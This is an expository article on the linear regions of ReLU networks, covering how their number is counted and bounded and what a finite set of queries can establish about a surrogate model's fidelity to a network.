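# Linear regions of ReLU networks and query budgets: how much of a network sampling can check

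## ReLU networks, linear regions and surrogate models

A ReLU network is a neural network whose hidden units output zero or a weighted sum of their inputs, whichever is larger. It divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many pieces, called linear regions, and computes one linear function on each. Even a small network can have an enormous number of regions. People who replace a network with a model they can read, such as a short decision tree, usually test whether the model behaves like the network by comparing the two on a finite list of inputs. How much this comparison can establish depends on how the inputs are distributed among the regions and on what "behaves like the network" means, which is not fully settled.

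### One linear function per region

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias to get a number z. It outputs max(0, z), and it is on if z is positive and off otherwise. Units that share the same inputs form a layer. Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and the layers before the final output are called hidden layers.

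Take any input and write down, for every hidden unit, a 1 if it is on and a 0 if it is off. That list is the input's activation pattern. A region is a full-dimensional set of inputs that share one activation pattern, where "full-dimensional" excludes sets without width, such as a line in a plane. (Other definitions are in use; Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found six that do not always give the same count.)

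The only step in the network that is not linear is max(0, z), and within a region that step does nothing complicated. A unit that is on passes z along unchanged, which is multiplication by 1. A unit that is off passes along zero, which is multiplication by 0. So put the ones and zeros of a layer's pattern on the diagonal of a matrix D, with zeros everywhere else, and the whole layer's ReLU step becomes multiplication by D. For a network with two hidden layers, weight matrices W₁, W₂, W₃ and bias vectors b₁, b₂, b₃, this gives

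f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃.

Multiplying out leaves f(x) = Ax + c, with

A = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₃D₂W₂D₁b₁ + W₃D₂b₂ + b₃.

A and c depend on the input x only through the pattern, which is the same throughout the region. (Strictly, a function of the form Ax + c is affine, but researchers in this field call it linear.) In *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020) derive the formula for any number of layers and note that every region is convex, since each unit's on/off condition is a linear inequality. At the border between two regions, some unit has z = 0 and contributes nothing whether it counts as on or off, so the linear pieces join without jumps.

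### Three units, seven regions

A network with two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units is small enough to work by hand. Let the units be

h₁ = max(0, x), h₂ = max(0, y), h₃ = max(0, x + y − 1),

and let the output be f = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃.

The three units switch on or off along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces, and the second crosses it to make four. The third line crosses both at different points, so it runs through three of the four pieces and splits each in two, which makes seven. Three units could have eight on/off patterns, but off, off, on never occurs because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1.

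| h₁, h₂, h₃ | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| off, off, off | x < 0, y < 0 | 0 |
| on, off, off | x > 0, y < 0, x + y < 1 | x |
| off, on, off | x < 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | y |
| on, on, off | x > 0, y > 0, x + y < 1 | x + y |
| on, off, on | y < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − 2y |
| off, on, on | x < 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − 2x − y |
| on, on, on | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 2 − x − y |

The matrix formula gives the same entries. For the pattern on, off, on, the diagonal of D is 1, 0, 1, which turns the output weights (1, 1, −2) into (1, 0, −2). Multiplying these by the hidden units' input weights, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), gives the slopes −1 and −2, and multiplying them by the biases (0, 0, −1) gives the constant 2. At the point (3, −1), the units output 3, 0 and 1, so f = 3 − 2 = 1, which equals 2 − x − 2y at that point.

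A second hidden layer makes the regions more complicated, because its units receive the first layer's output instead of the original input. Sudjianto and colleagues describe a network with two units in the first hidden layer and four in the second. The first layer divides the plane into quarters. In the quarter where both first-layer units are on, the four second-layer units draw four crossing lines, which make 11 pieces. In each of the two quarters where only one is on, the second layer receives a single varying number, so the four lines are parallel and make five pieces. Where both are off, the second layer's input is constant and the quarter is not divided. The six units therefore produce 22 regions in total. In the input space, the boundary of a second-layer unit is a line that bends wherever it meets a first-layer boundary. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz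 and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a similar example.

### Surrogates, queries and fidelity

A surrogate is a simpler model that stands in for the network, such as a decision tree, a rule list or a linear formula with few terms. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to search a class of readable models for the one that minimises the mismatch with the network plus a penalty for complexity. The surrogate is trained on the network's labels, not real-world ones. Each evaluation of the network on a chosen input is a query, which returns either the network's numerical scores or only its label.

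An early example is TREPAN, an algorithm from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995) that grows a decision tree by querying a network. In ordinary tree-growing methods, few training examples reach the bottom of the tree, so the splits there are based on little data. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions along the branch and queries the network on them, so it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing a split.

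Fidelity is how often, or how closely, the surrogate's output matches the network's on a stated set or distribution of inputs. Craven and Shavlik measured it as the percentage of test examples on which tree and network chose the same class, and got between 85.7 and 95.9 per cent on four datasets. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate loses fidelity when it gets an answer right that the network gets wrong. On Craven and Shavlik's DNA promoter data, the tree classified 87.6 per cent of the test examples correctly but agreed with the network on only 85.7 per cent. In the experiments of *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates could follow a network closely and still predict real outcomes poorly.

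People still build surrogates this way. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model wrote surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models from queries alone. The surrogates were least faithful for the neural networks, although the researchers had expected the tree models to be hardest. For the neural networks, R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces, averaged 0.941, with a low of 0.923. The surrogate's log-odds differed from the network's by 0.269 on average, which multiplies or divides the predicted odds by about 1.3. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the claim the surrogate has to support.

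### Four meanings of "globally faithful"

Suppose someone replaces the seven-region network with a surrogate made of six rules. The rules copy the table, except that a single rule, 2 − x − y, covers both cases in which x and y are positive. The surrogate is wrong only in the small triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), by as much as 2 near the origin. If the permitted inputs are the square from −2 to 2 on each axis, is the surrogate globally faithful?

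The weakest meaning of the phrase is agreement on average under a stated input distribution. With the same surrogate and network, the six rules score 100 per cent if every input in practice has x above 1, and zero if every input comes from the triangle. Most published figures are averages of this kind, including some with "global" in their name. In *Joint Explainability-Performance Optimization With Surrogate Models for AI-Driven Edge Services* (2025), for example, "Global Fidelity" is the mean squared difference between surrogate and network over a set of data points. Such an average is informative about inputs similar to those used to compute it, but does not guarantee agreement on any single input.

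Another standard is agreement on most of the input volume. The triangle has area ½ and the square has area 16, so the six rules are right on 31/32 of the square, or 96.9 per cent. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) introduced a formal version of this standard, (ε, δ)-functional equivalence, which is used in research on copying networks through queries. Two models meet it on a set S if, for an input drawn at random from S, their outputs differ by no more than ε with probability at least 1 − δ. (*Navigating the Deep* (2025) uses the relative difference instead.) If S is the whole input space and every point is equally likely, the outputs must be within ε of each other on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the volume.

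Agreement by volume is average agreement under a uniform distribution, and in practice it can differ greatly from agreement on real data. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) points out that real data tend to concentrate on a thin, low-dimensional part of the input space. A surrogate can therefore match the network on nearly all the data and almost none of the volume, or the reverse.

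Agreement within each region is stricter than agreement by volume because the surrogate has to meet the standard in every region separately, for instance by coming within ε of the network on at least 1 − δ of that region's volume. The six rules fail because they are wrong everywhere in one of the seven regions, however small that region is. A surrogate that passes in every region also passes for the volume as a whole. The network is linear on each region, so if the surrogate is also linear across a region of a space with d inputs, exact agreement at d + 1 points of the region that do not all lie on one hyperplane proves agreement throughout it. In the plane, that takes three points. A decision tree with a constant answer in each leaf can never match a sloping function exactly, so for trees the comparison has to be between labels, or between scores within a tolerance.

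In the strongest sense, a surrogate is faithful if it agrees with the original network on every input. Jagielski and colleagues call this functional equivalence and note that it guarantees perfect fidelity under every input distribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* reserves the word "faithful" for such surrogates and calls those that need to agree only on a finite set of points "empirical". It also describes compromises, such as requiring exact agreement only on plausible inputs.

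Checking a network on most of its input volume can be far weaker than checking it on every input. Three ReLU units can make a spike at one value of one input coordinate, and a further unit can stay off unless ten such spikes coincide. Using a construction of this size, Jagielski and colleagues show that a network 3k units wide can output zero on all but a p⁻ᵏ share of its inputs, where p is the number of values each coordinate can take. With 256 levels per pixel and k = 10, the network is 30 units wide and its output is nonzero on fewer than one input in 10²⁴. A surrogate that always outputs zero would match the network on any realistic number of random queries, but it would be wrong on every input where the network's output is nonzero.

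Each meaning of agreement needs its own test. A random sample can estimate agreement on average and, if the sample is uniform, agreement by volume. Checking agreement within each region requires knowing how many regions there are and how to reach them. Checking agreement on every input generally requires the network's weights, or a way to recover them from queries.

### Two example networks

Two networks serve as running examples. Sudjianto and colleagues trained the first, the credit network, on data from FICO, the American credit-scoring company, to sort credit cases into two classes. The second, the digit network, is invented for the arithmetic, and its size is typical of textbook networks that classify 28-by-28-pixel images of single handwritten digits.

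| | Credit network | Digit network |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 35 | 784 |
| Hidden layers | 4 of 40 units | 2 of 256 units |
| Outputs | 1 | 10 |
| Parameters (weights and biases) | 6,401 | 269,322 |
| Hidden units in all | 160 | 512 |
| Conceivable on/off patterns | 2¹⁶⁰ ≈ 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 2⁵¹² ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

The last row gives only an upper bound, because geometry rules out some patterns here, as it ruled out one of the eight above. Both networks are still far too large for the methods that work in two dimensions. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) check a surrogate of a two-input model on a fine mesh of points, and warn that they do so only for illustration. For the credit network, a mesh with just two values per input would need 34 billion points.

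A classifier usually converts its final scores into probabilities, with a logistic function if there is one output and a softmax if there are several. These functions are nonlinear, so the linear formula applies to the scores before conversion, which already determine the label.

### Networks without linear regions

Exact region counts exist only for piecewise-linear networks, which include more than plain ReLU networks. Huchette and colleagues list several other piecewise-linear activation functions, and they treat the convolutional networks common in image recognition as a special case of fully connected networks.

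The usual transformer, the architecture behind large language models, does not divide its input space into linear regions. Its attention layers use softmax to set how much each part of the input counts, and many transformers replace ReLU with smooth activation functions such as GELU or SiLU. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) shows that models built from such parts are real-analytic in their input embeddings, the vectors that represent the text. A real-analytic function equals its own Taylor series around every point. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove a similar theorem and use the standard fact that a real-analytic function is zero only on a set of no volume unless it is zero everywhere. The difference between such a transformer and a linear function is also real-analytic, so if the two agree on any patch of input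 space, however small, they agree everywhere. The transformer is therefore either linear throughout or linear on no patch, and it has no separate pieces to count. A transformer that keeps ReLU units between softmax attention layers still has a finite number of on/off patterns, but the function is generally curved within each of them.

Some papers give region counts for transformers. Gu, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers for Maxout Networks*, derive a count that grows exponentially with depth, but it is a count of regions in the piecewise-linear functions that a transformer can approximate. They state that transformers themselves are not piecewise linear.

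The sampling arguments carry over without change because they don't depend on the function the model computes. If a set of inputs holds a share p of the probability, then Q independent random queries all miss it with probability (1 − p)^Q. The triangle where the six rules were wrong covers 1/32 of the square, so twenty uniform queries all miss it 53 per cent of the time. Twenty random prompts to a language model are likewise 53 per cent likely to miss a set of prompts that holds 1/32 of the probability.

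## Calculating the number of regions

Some on/off patterns never occur, so counting all possible patterns overcounts the regions. For the first hidden layer, a formula gives the exact number of regions from the numbers of inputs and units. Regions are harder to count in later layers, but mathematicians have proved upper and lower bounds on the maximum number for a network of a given shape and estimated the average number for networks with random weights.

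### The first hidden layer

A first-layer unit switches on or off where its weighted sum z is zero. These points form a line when there are two inputs, a plane when there are three, and a hyperplane (a flat set of d − 1 dimensions) when there are d. The number of regions of a layer with m units is therefore the number of pieces that m hyperplanes cut a d-dimensional space into.

Suppose the hyperplanes are in general position. In the plane, this means no two lines are parallel and no three pass through the same point. In d dimensions, it means any p ≤ d hyperplanes meet in a set of dimension d − p, and no point lies on more than d hyperplanes.

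We can count the regions by adding the hyperplanes one at a time and counting the new regions each one creates. *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks* (Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio, 2013) does this for lines in the plane. The m-th line crosses the m − 1 earlier lines at m − 1 different points, which divide it into m segments. Each segment splits one old region in two, so the new line adds m regions.

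The same argument works in any dimension. Write r(m, d) for the number of regions that m hyperplanes make in d dimensions. The earlier hyperplanes cut the new one into r(m − 1, d − 1) pieces, because the new one is itself a space of d − 1 dimensions. Each piece splits one old region, so

r(m, d) = r(m − 1, d) + r(m − 1, d − 1).

With no hyperplanes there is one region, and a space of zero dimensions is a single point, so r(0, d) = r(m, 0) = 1. The binomial coefficient C(m, i), the number of ways to choose i things from m, follows a similar rule: C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1). Adding these up from i = 0 to d gives the solution:

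r(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d).

This is a special case of a theorem that Thomas Zaslavsky published in 1975. For the three lines of the seven-region network, it gives 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. For 16 units and 4 inputs, it gives 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517, which is under 4 per cent of the 65,536 conceivable patterns.

If there are at least as many inputs as units, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and equals 2^m, so every pattern occurs. This also follows directly when the units' weight vectors are linearly independent, because the m weighted sums can then take any combination of values, and so any combination of signs. If there are far more units than inputs, the last term dominates and the count is roughly m^d/d!.

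The credit network has 40 first-layer units and 35 inputs, so the sum is 2⁴⁰ minus the five binomial coefficients from C(40,36) to C(40,40). That gives 1,099,511,525,685 regions, or about 1.1 trillion. The digit network has more inputs (784) than first-layer units (256), so its first layer makes 2²⁵⁶ regions, or about 10⁷⁷.

These two numbers are the actual counts over the whole input space, not just worst cases, for any weights in general position, and almost all weights are. Pascanu and colleagues point out that an arbitrarily small change to the weights puts any set of hyperplanes in general position. The exceptions involve an exact coincidence, such as two identical units, a unit whose weights are all zero, or a layer with more units than inputs and no biases, whose hyperplanes all pass through the origin. Training from random starting weights rarely produces such a coincidence unless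 someone introduces it, for instance by pruning.

Later layers divide these regions further and never merge two different patterns, so the whole credit network has at least 1.1 trillion regions and the whole digit network has at least 10⁷⁷.

### Regions inside the box of valid inputs

Real inputs occupy only part of the input space. For example, a pixel's brightness usually runs from 0 to 1, so valid images lie in a box, and some regions may lie entirely outside it. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) defines a separate count, the number of distinct nonempty regions on a stated domain. All seven regions of the three-unit network meet the square from −2 to 2, but only two of them have any area in the square from 0 to 1.

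The number of regions that meet the box has to be calculated from the trained weights, because the architecture doesn't determine it. Pascanu and colleagues prove that any set of hyperplanes can be shrunk and shifted until all its regions meet a given ball, so for some weights the box contains a piece of every first-layer region. For other weights, it contains pieces of very few. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that multiplying all of a network's biases by the same constant moves regions into or out of the box without changing the total number of regions.

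### How depth can multiply regions

In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) give a simple upper bound of 2^N regions for N hidden units, then use folding to work out how close a deep network can come to that bound.

Take one input x between 0 and 1, and two units combined as

g(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

As x goes from 0 to ½, g rises from 0 to 1, and as x goes from ½ to 1, g falls back to 0. The layer folds the interval in half, so the next layer receives each value between 0 and 1 from two values of x, and any break it makes appears twice in the original input. Applying g again gives four linear pieces, and L layers give 2^L. Ten such layers contain 20 units and make 1,024 pieces between 0 and 1, while a single layer of 20 units can make at most 21 on the entire line.

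With d inputs, Montúfar and colleagues assign an equal share of each layer's units to each input and fold every coordinate separately. If layer l has n_l units, its share per input is ⌊n_l/d⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and the layer makes ⌊n_l/d⌋^d copies of whatever comes after it. The last layer, L, cuts each copy with hyperplanes in general position. The largest possible count is therefore at least

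⌊n₁/d⌋^d × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/d⌋^d × r(n_L, d),

as long as every layer has at least d units. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2018), in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, improve this by turning one unit in each group to face the other way. In the original construction all units are off at one end of the line, and a piece where everything is off is constant, so later layers cannot cut it. Turning a unit around removes that dead piece and raises each ⌊n_l/d⌋ in the formula to ⌊n_l/d⌋ + 1, if every layer has at least 3d units. For a single input, they prove that the maximum is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1) when each layer has at least three units.

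For the credit network, the original lower bound is only 1.1 trillion regions, which a single layer already has. Dividing 40 units among 35 inputs leaves one whole unit per input, and one unit cannot fold the input space. But a network can ignore some of its inputs, so extra inputs never reduce the maximum number of regions. Serra and colleagues' version of the bound therefore allows the formula to be applied to fewer inputs. Using 13 inputs for the credit network gives a lower bound of about 6 × 10³³ regions, and using 85 for the digit network gives about 7 × 10¹²⁰.

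### Upper bounds and bottlenecks

Folding shows how many regions a network can have with some choice of weights. In 2017 Montúfar proved an upper bound that holds for every choice by applying the hyperplane formula to each layer and multiplying the results. Layer l contributes a factor of r(n_l, d_l), where d_l is the smallest of the number of inputs and the widths of the layers up to l, because the output of a narrow layer cannot vary in more dimensions than the layer has units, and later layers cannot add dimensions.

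Serra and colleagues tighten this by also keeping track of how many units are off. If only k first-layer units are on in some region, the layer's output varies in at most k dimensions there, and the second layer can cut the region into at most r(n₂, k) pieces. Their bound is the sum of the products C(n₁, j₁) × … × C(n_L, j_L) over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L in which no j_l exceeds d and no two of them, j_k and j_l with k earlier than l, add up to more than n_k. (No j_l can exceed its own layer's width either.)

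For the six-unit network described earlier, with two inputs and layers of two and four units, the simple bound is 2⁶ = 64 and Montúfar's is 4 × 11 = 44. The bound of Serra and colleagues is 22, the sum of 11 for j₁ = 0, 2 × 5 = 10 for j₁ = 1, and 1 for j₁ = 2. This equals the actual number of regions, and the terms match the counts for the quarters of the plane.

| | Credit network | Digit network |
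|---|---|---|
| First layer alone, actual count | 1.1 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ |
| Largest possible count is at least (Serra and colleagues) | 6 × 10³³ | 7 × 10¹²⁰ |
| Largest possible count is at most (Serra and colleagues) | 2.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 6.9 × 10¹⁵³ |
| Largest possible count is at most (Montúfar, 2017) | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |
| All patterns, 2^N | 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ |

Montúfar's bound is almost equal to 2^N for the credit network and exactly equal to it for the digit network, because neither has a layer narrow enough to lower the bound noticeably. Counting the units that are off removes about 84 per cent of the patterns for the credit network and 48 per cent for the digit network, which is a small reduction for numbers this large.

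For networks with many inputs, depth can lower the maximum number of regions. With 784 inputs, a single layer of 512 units can have all 2⁵¹² possible regions, but two layers of 256 can have at most 52 per cent of that. Serra and colleagues prove that when a network has at least as many inputs as hidden units in total, one wide layer can always make more regions than the same units split into several equal layers. The familiar claim that deep networks have exponentially more regions than shallow ones applies to networks with few inputs.

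Researchers are still refining these bounds. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) notes that work on the maximum number of regions spans more than a decade, and *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026) lists similar results for convolutional and graph neural networks.

### The average over random weights

We can learn little about a particular network from the maximum number of regions, or from the minimum, which is one region when all weights and biases are zero. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that the folding constructions are fragile. One known network makes a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the teeth disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had argued, correctly, that a small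 enough change to the weights never destroys regions, but they conceded that the weights that achieve a high count might be very improbable.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick therefore bound the average. Their theorem is about a network with N hidden units, d inputs, one output and random weights and biases, and it makes these assumptions:

- No two connections are forced to share a weight, which excludes convolutional networks.
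- The weights have a probability density, and so does any group of biases once all the other parameters are fixed.
- Slopes are moderate. For every unit, every input and every m ≥ 1, the average of the m-th power of the length of the gradient of z is at most C_grad^m, for some constant C_grad.
- Biases are spread out. Given all the other parameters, the joint density of any k biases is at most C_bias^k, for some constant C_bias.

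Then there is a constant T, depending only on C_grad and C_bias, such that in any large enough cube the average number of regions per unit of volume is at most

(TN)^d/d! if N ≥ d, and 2^N if N ≤ d.

The formula does not include depth. In a network with one input, a region ends where some unit's z crosses zero, so a unit makes many regions only if its z crosses zero many times. If z has moderate slopes, it must either swing up and down over a wide range or have a bias exactly at the level where many small swings occur. Random weights seldom produce either. Each unit therefore adds a few borders over a given length of input, whatever its layer, and the total along a line is proportional to N. In d dimensions, the number of regions is proportional to N^d.

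The theorem doesn't give a usable number for the credit network, although the network's 160 units and 35 inputs put it under the first branch. T is unspecified, and the formula raises it to the 35th power, so doubling T multiplies the bound by about 34 billion. The theorem also bounds an average over random draws of the weights, and any single network may be far from that average. It allows the weights to be correlated, so in principle it covers networks during training, but nothing guarantees that C_grad and C_bias stay small.

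Hanin and Rolnick also give a rougher, unproven argument that a deep network should on average have about as many regions in the whole space as a single layer with the same number of units. For the credit network this means 160 hyperplanes in 35 dimensions, or about 3 × 10³⁵ regions. (The approximation N^d/d! gives a figure 40 times larger, because 160 is not much greater than 35.) They assume wide layers, and 40 units is not very wide for 35 inputs, so the estimate could easily be wrong by several powers of ten. The estimate is still larger than the lower bound of 6 × 10³³ on the maximum, which suggests that folding is an inefficient way to make regions when there are many inputs.

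### Slices through trained networks

Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST to see how training changes the number of regions. MNIST is a standard set of handwritten digits in the same 784-pixel format that the digit network uses. They could not count regions in 784 dimensions, so they counted them on infinite two-dimensional planes, each passing through the origin and two random training images. They averaged the counts over five planes per network and ten training runs per architecture.

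On such a plane, the network is a function of two inputs, so the expected count is about N²/2, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. The measured counts started near N²/2, fell slightly early in training, and then recovered. Over 20 passes through the data, they changed little and never grew exponentially. In the companion paper, Hanin and Rolnick found the same along straight lines, where the number of regions stayed close to the number of units.

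Digit recognition might not need many regions, so they also tried tasks where more regions should help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels on points in the plane. These networks began with about 4,608 regions, which is 96²/2. Memorising more points raised the count, but only to a small multiple of its initial value, whatever the learning rate. This is good evidence that training does not produce the folding constructions.

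These counts are weaker evidence about the whole input space, since they all cover only one or two dimensions. If the digit network also behaves like 512 hyperplanes in general position, a line through it crosses about 513 regions and a plane about 131,000. A three-dimensional slice would cross about 22 million, and a ten-dimensional slice about 3 × 10²⁰. A picture of a plane can therefore look simple even when the space around it contains more regions than anyone could check.

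### Why "surprisingly few" is still too many

Hanin and Rolnick's paper compares N^d/d! with counts that grow exponentially with depth. N^d/d! is much smaller when d is small. For d = 2 inputs and N = 96 units, it is 4,608, compared with 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

The saving shrinks as the number of inputs d grows, and it disappears at d = N. For the digit network, with 512 units and 784 inputs, N^d/d! would be more than 10¹⁹³, which exceeds the number of conceivable patterns. The theorem's second branch applies instead and gives 2^N. Hanin and Rolnick do not need to prove that branch, because N units have only 2^N conceivable patterns. The saving disappears for the same reason as in a single layer. Hyperplanes leave out patterns only when there are too few dimensions to separate them all, and 784 dimensions are enough for 512 hyperplanes.

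The average-case theorem therefore doesn't rule anything out for the digit network. The first layer's 2²⁵⁶ regions are still a firm lower limit, because that count involves no average and no unknown constant. A query budget divided by any of these figures is practically zero.

### Six definitions of a region

All these counts depend on what counts as one region. These are the six definitions that Stargalla and colleagues found in the literature:

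| Name | What counts as one region |
|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with one activation pattern, even if they form a set without width |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set is full-dimensional |
| Convex region | One piece when the space is divided into as few full-dimensional convex pieces as possible, fitting together face to face, with the network linear on each |
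| Open connected region | A largest possible connected open set on which the network is linear |
| Closed connected region | A largest possible connected set on which the network is linear, which may include thin slices along a neighbour |
| Affine region | All inputs on which the network computes one particular linear function, connected or not |

The counts never increase from one row to the next. The first two definitions depend on the units inside the network, and the other four depend only on the function the network computes. The hyperplane formula and Hanin and Rolnick's theorem count proper activation regions.

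Stargalla and colleagues give the example of a six-unit network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). It has eight activation regions, six of them proper. Its function has three linear pieces, one of which is not convex and has to be split. There are therefore four convex regions, and three regions under each of the remaining definitions.

For most networks, the choice of definition matters less than this example suggests. Hanin and Rolnick prove that, for almost all weights, two activation regions have different linear functions if every layer has at least one active unit in both. Regions merge mainly where an entire layer is inactive and the output is constant. But Stargalla and colleagues trace several small errors in published papers to confusion between definitions, so anyone who quotes a count should state which definition it uses.

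### The difficulty of counting exactly

Stargalla and colleagues prove that computing the exact number of regions from a network's weights is intractable in general, even for a network with one hidden layer and under all six definitions. The problem is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P hard"), meaning a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of counting problems, such as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Computer scientists generally believe that no such methods exist.

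The hyperplane formula is easy to evaluate, but it gives the exact count only when the hyperplanes are in general position. The hardness proof uses weights that break this condition, such as units that each compute the difference of two inputs. Take three inputs and the units max(0, x − y), max(0, y − z) and max(0, x − z). The formula for three hyperplanes in three dimensions gives eight regions, but the activation pattern depends only on the order of x, y and z, so there are only six. With many inputs and an arbitrary choice of which pairs to compare, there is no known fast way to count the regions. An ordinary trained layer has no such exact coincidences in its weights, so its regions are easy to count with the formula.

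For networks with two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the function has more than one linear piece is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has a solution. Stargalla and colleagues convert a formula with n variables into a network with n inputs. If the formula has no solution, the network outputs zero everywhere. If it has a solution, the output has a small bump at the matching corner of the unit cube. Deciding whether the function has more than one piece therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution.

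The same idea shows that even approximating the count is hard. Networks with three or more hidden layers can be built to have one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if it has one, where n is the number of inputs. With 35 inputs, 2ⁿ + 1 is about 34 billion. An algorithm that always returned more than 1/(2ⁿ + 1) of the true count, without exceeding it, could tell the two cases apart, so finding such an estimate is NP-hard. A somewhat weaker result holds for two hidden layers, where the fraction of the true count that is hard to guarantee still shrinks almost exponentially with the number of inputs.

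These approximation results apply to the four definitions based on the function but not to activation regions, because the units in such a network divide the space whether or not the output has a bump. Activation regions can at least be counted by going through all 2^N patterns and testing whether each one occurs with linear programming, a standard technique for systems of linear inequalities. This method is simple and needs little memory. Each test is fast, but the credit network would need 10⁴⁸ of them.

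These hardness results all concern the worst case. Stargalla and colleagues suggest that regions might be easier to count in networks trained in the usual way, given Hanin and Rolnick's evidence that these networks have fewer of them. Researchers have counted the regions of small trained networks exactly.

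## Counting regions in trained networks

Faster methods look only for on/off patterns that occur, instead of testing every conceivable one. They can find every region of a network with a few inputs and a few dozen hidden units. For the credit network, only the regions that contain data points are few enough to list. There are still thousands of them, so it matters whether the network behaves differently from one region to another.

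### Walking from region to region

The regions fill the input space without gaps, so a search that keeps crossing from each region to its neighbours eventually reaches all of them. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi do this with linear programming:

1. Run any input through the network and write down its activation pattern.
2. Turn the pattern into one linear inequality per hidden unit. Together, the inequalities define the region.
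3. For each unit, loosen its inequality slightly, keep all the others, and solve a linear program to see how far a point can now move in that direction. If the point gets past the old limit, the inequality is one of the region's sides. If it doesn't, the other inequalities already imply this one.
4. For each side, flip that unit's entry in the pattern. This gives the pattern of the neighbour across that side. Add it to a waiting list if it is new.
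5. Take the next pattern from the waiting list and go back to step 2. Stop when the list is empty.

In the seven-region network, the point (3, −1) has the pattern on, off, on, which means x ≥ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y ≥ 1. Loosening x ≥ 0 to x ≥ −1 doesn't change the region, because the other two inequalities imply x ≥ 1. Loosening either of the others enlarges it. The region therefore has two neighbours, one across y = 0 and one across x + y = 1.

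The search solves one linear program per hidden unit for every region it finds, which is 160 per region for the credit network. At a million linear programs a second, finding the 1.1 trillion regions the network certainly has would take more than five years, and finding the rough estimate of 3 × 10³⁵ regions would take about 10²⁴ years. Rounding errors can also make the search miss a very small region. With 3 inputs and one layer of 16 units, the hyperplane formula gives 697 regions, but the average count over five networks was 696.8, so one search presumably missed a region.

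### Full counts with four and five inputs

Gaines and Bi trained small networks to separate three clusters of random points and counted all their regions, using 32 processors for up to twelve hours. The table compares the average counts for networks with layers of 16 units to the number of regions that one layer with the same total number of units would have. Hanin and Rolnick's rough argument predicts this second number for a deep network.

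| Hidden layers | 4 inputs, counted | 4 inputs, predicted | 5 inputs, counted | 5 inputs, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 2,517 | 6,885 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 41,449 | 269,000 | 242,825 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 213,053 | 1.78 million | 1.93 million |
| 4 | 624,000 | 679,121 | 5.03 million | 8.30 million |

The prediction is within 10 per cent of the count in every case but the last, where it is 65 per cent too high. These counts cover the whole input space, so they support the argument better than counts on planes through it. The prediction is much worse for layers no wider than the input. Networks with 4 inputs and four layers of 4 units had 448 regions on average, but the prediction was 2,517. The credit network is closer to that shape, with 40 units per layer and 35 inputs, so 3 × 10³⁵ is more likely too high than too low.

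A region could have as many neighbours as the network has hidden units, but Gaines and Bi prove that for almost all weights the average number of neighbours is at most 2d, where d is the number of inputs. The proof adds units one at a time, starting with the first layer. Each new unit's boundary is made of flat pieces, and each piece cuts one old region in two, so the number of regions grows by the number of pieces. Each piece is also a new side, and each edge of a piece cuts an old side in two. The pieces have d − 1 dimensions, so by the same argument one dimension lower, they have at most 2(d − 1) edges on average. Two pieces share each edge, so there are at most d − 1 distinct edges per piece on average. Each new region therefore adds at most 1 + (d − 1) = d sides on average, and because each side belongs to two regions, the average region has at most 2d sides.

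In the largest networks they counted, regions averaged 7.85 neighbours with 4 inputs and 9.80 with 5. They also prove that every region has at least d neighbours, or as many as there are first-layer units if that is fewer. So each region in the credit network has at least 35 neighbours, and the average is at most 70.

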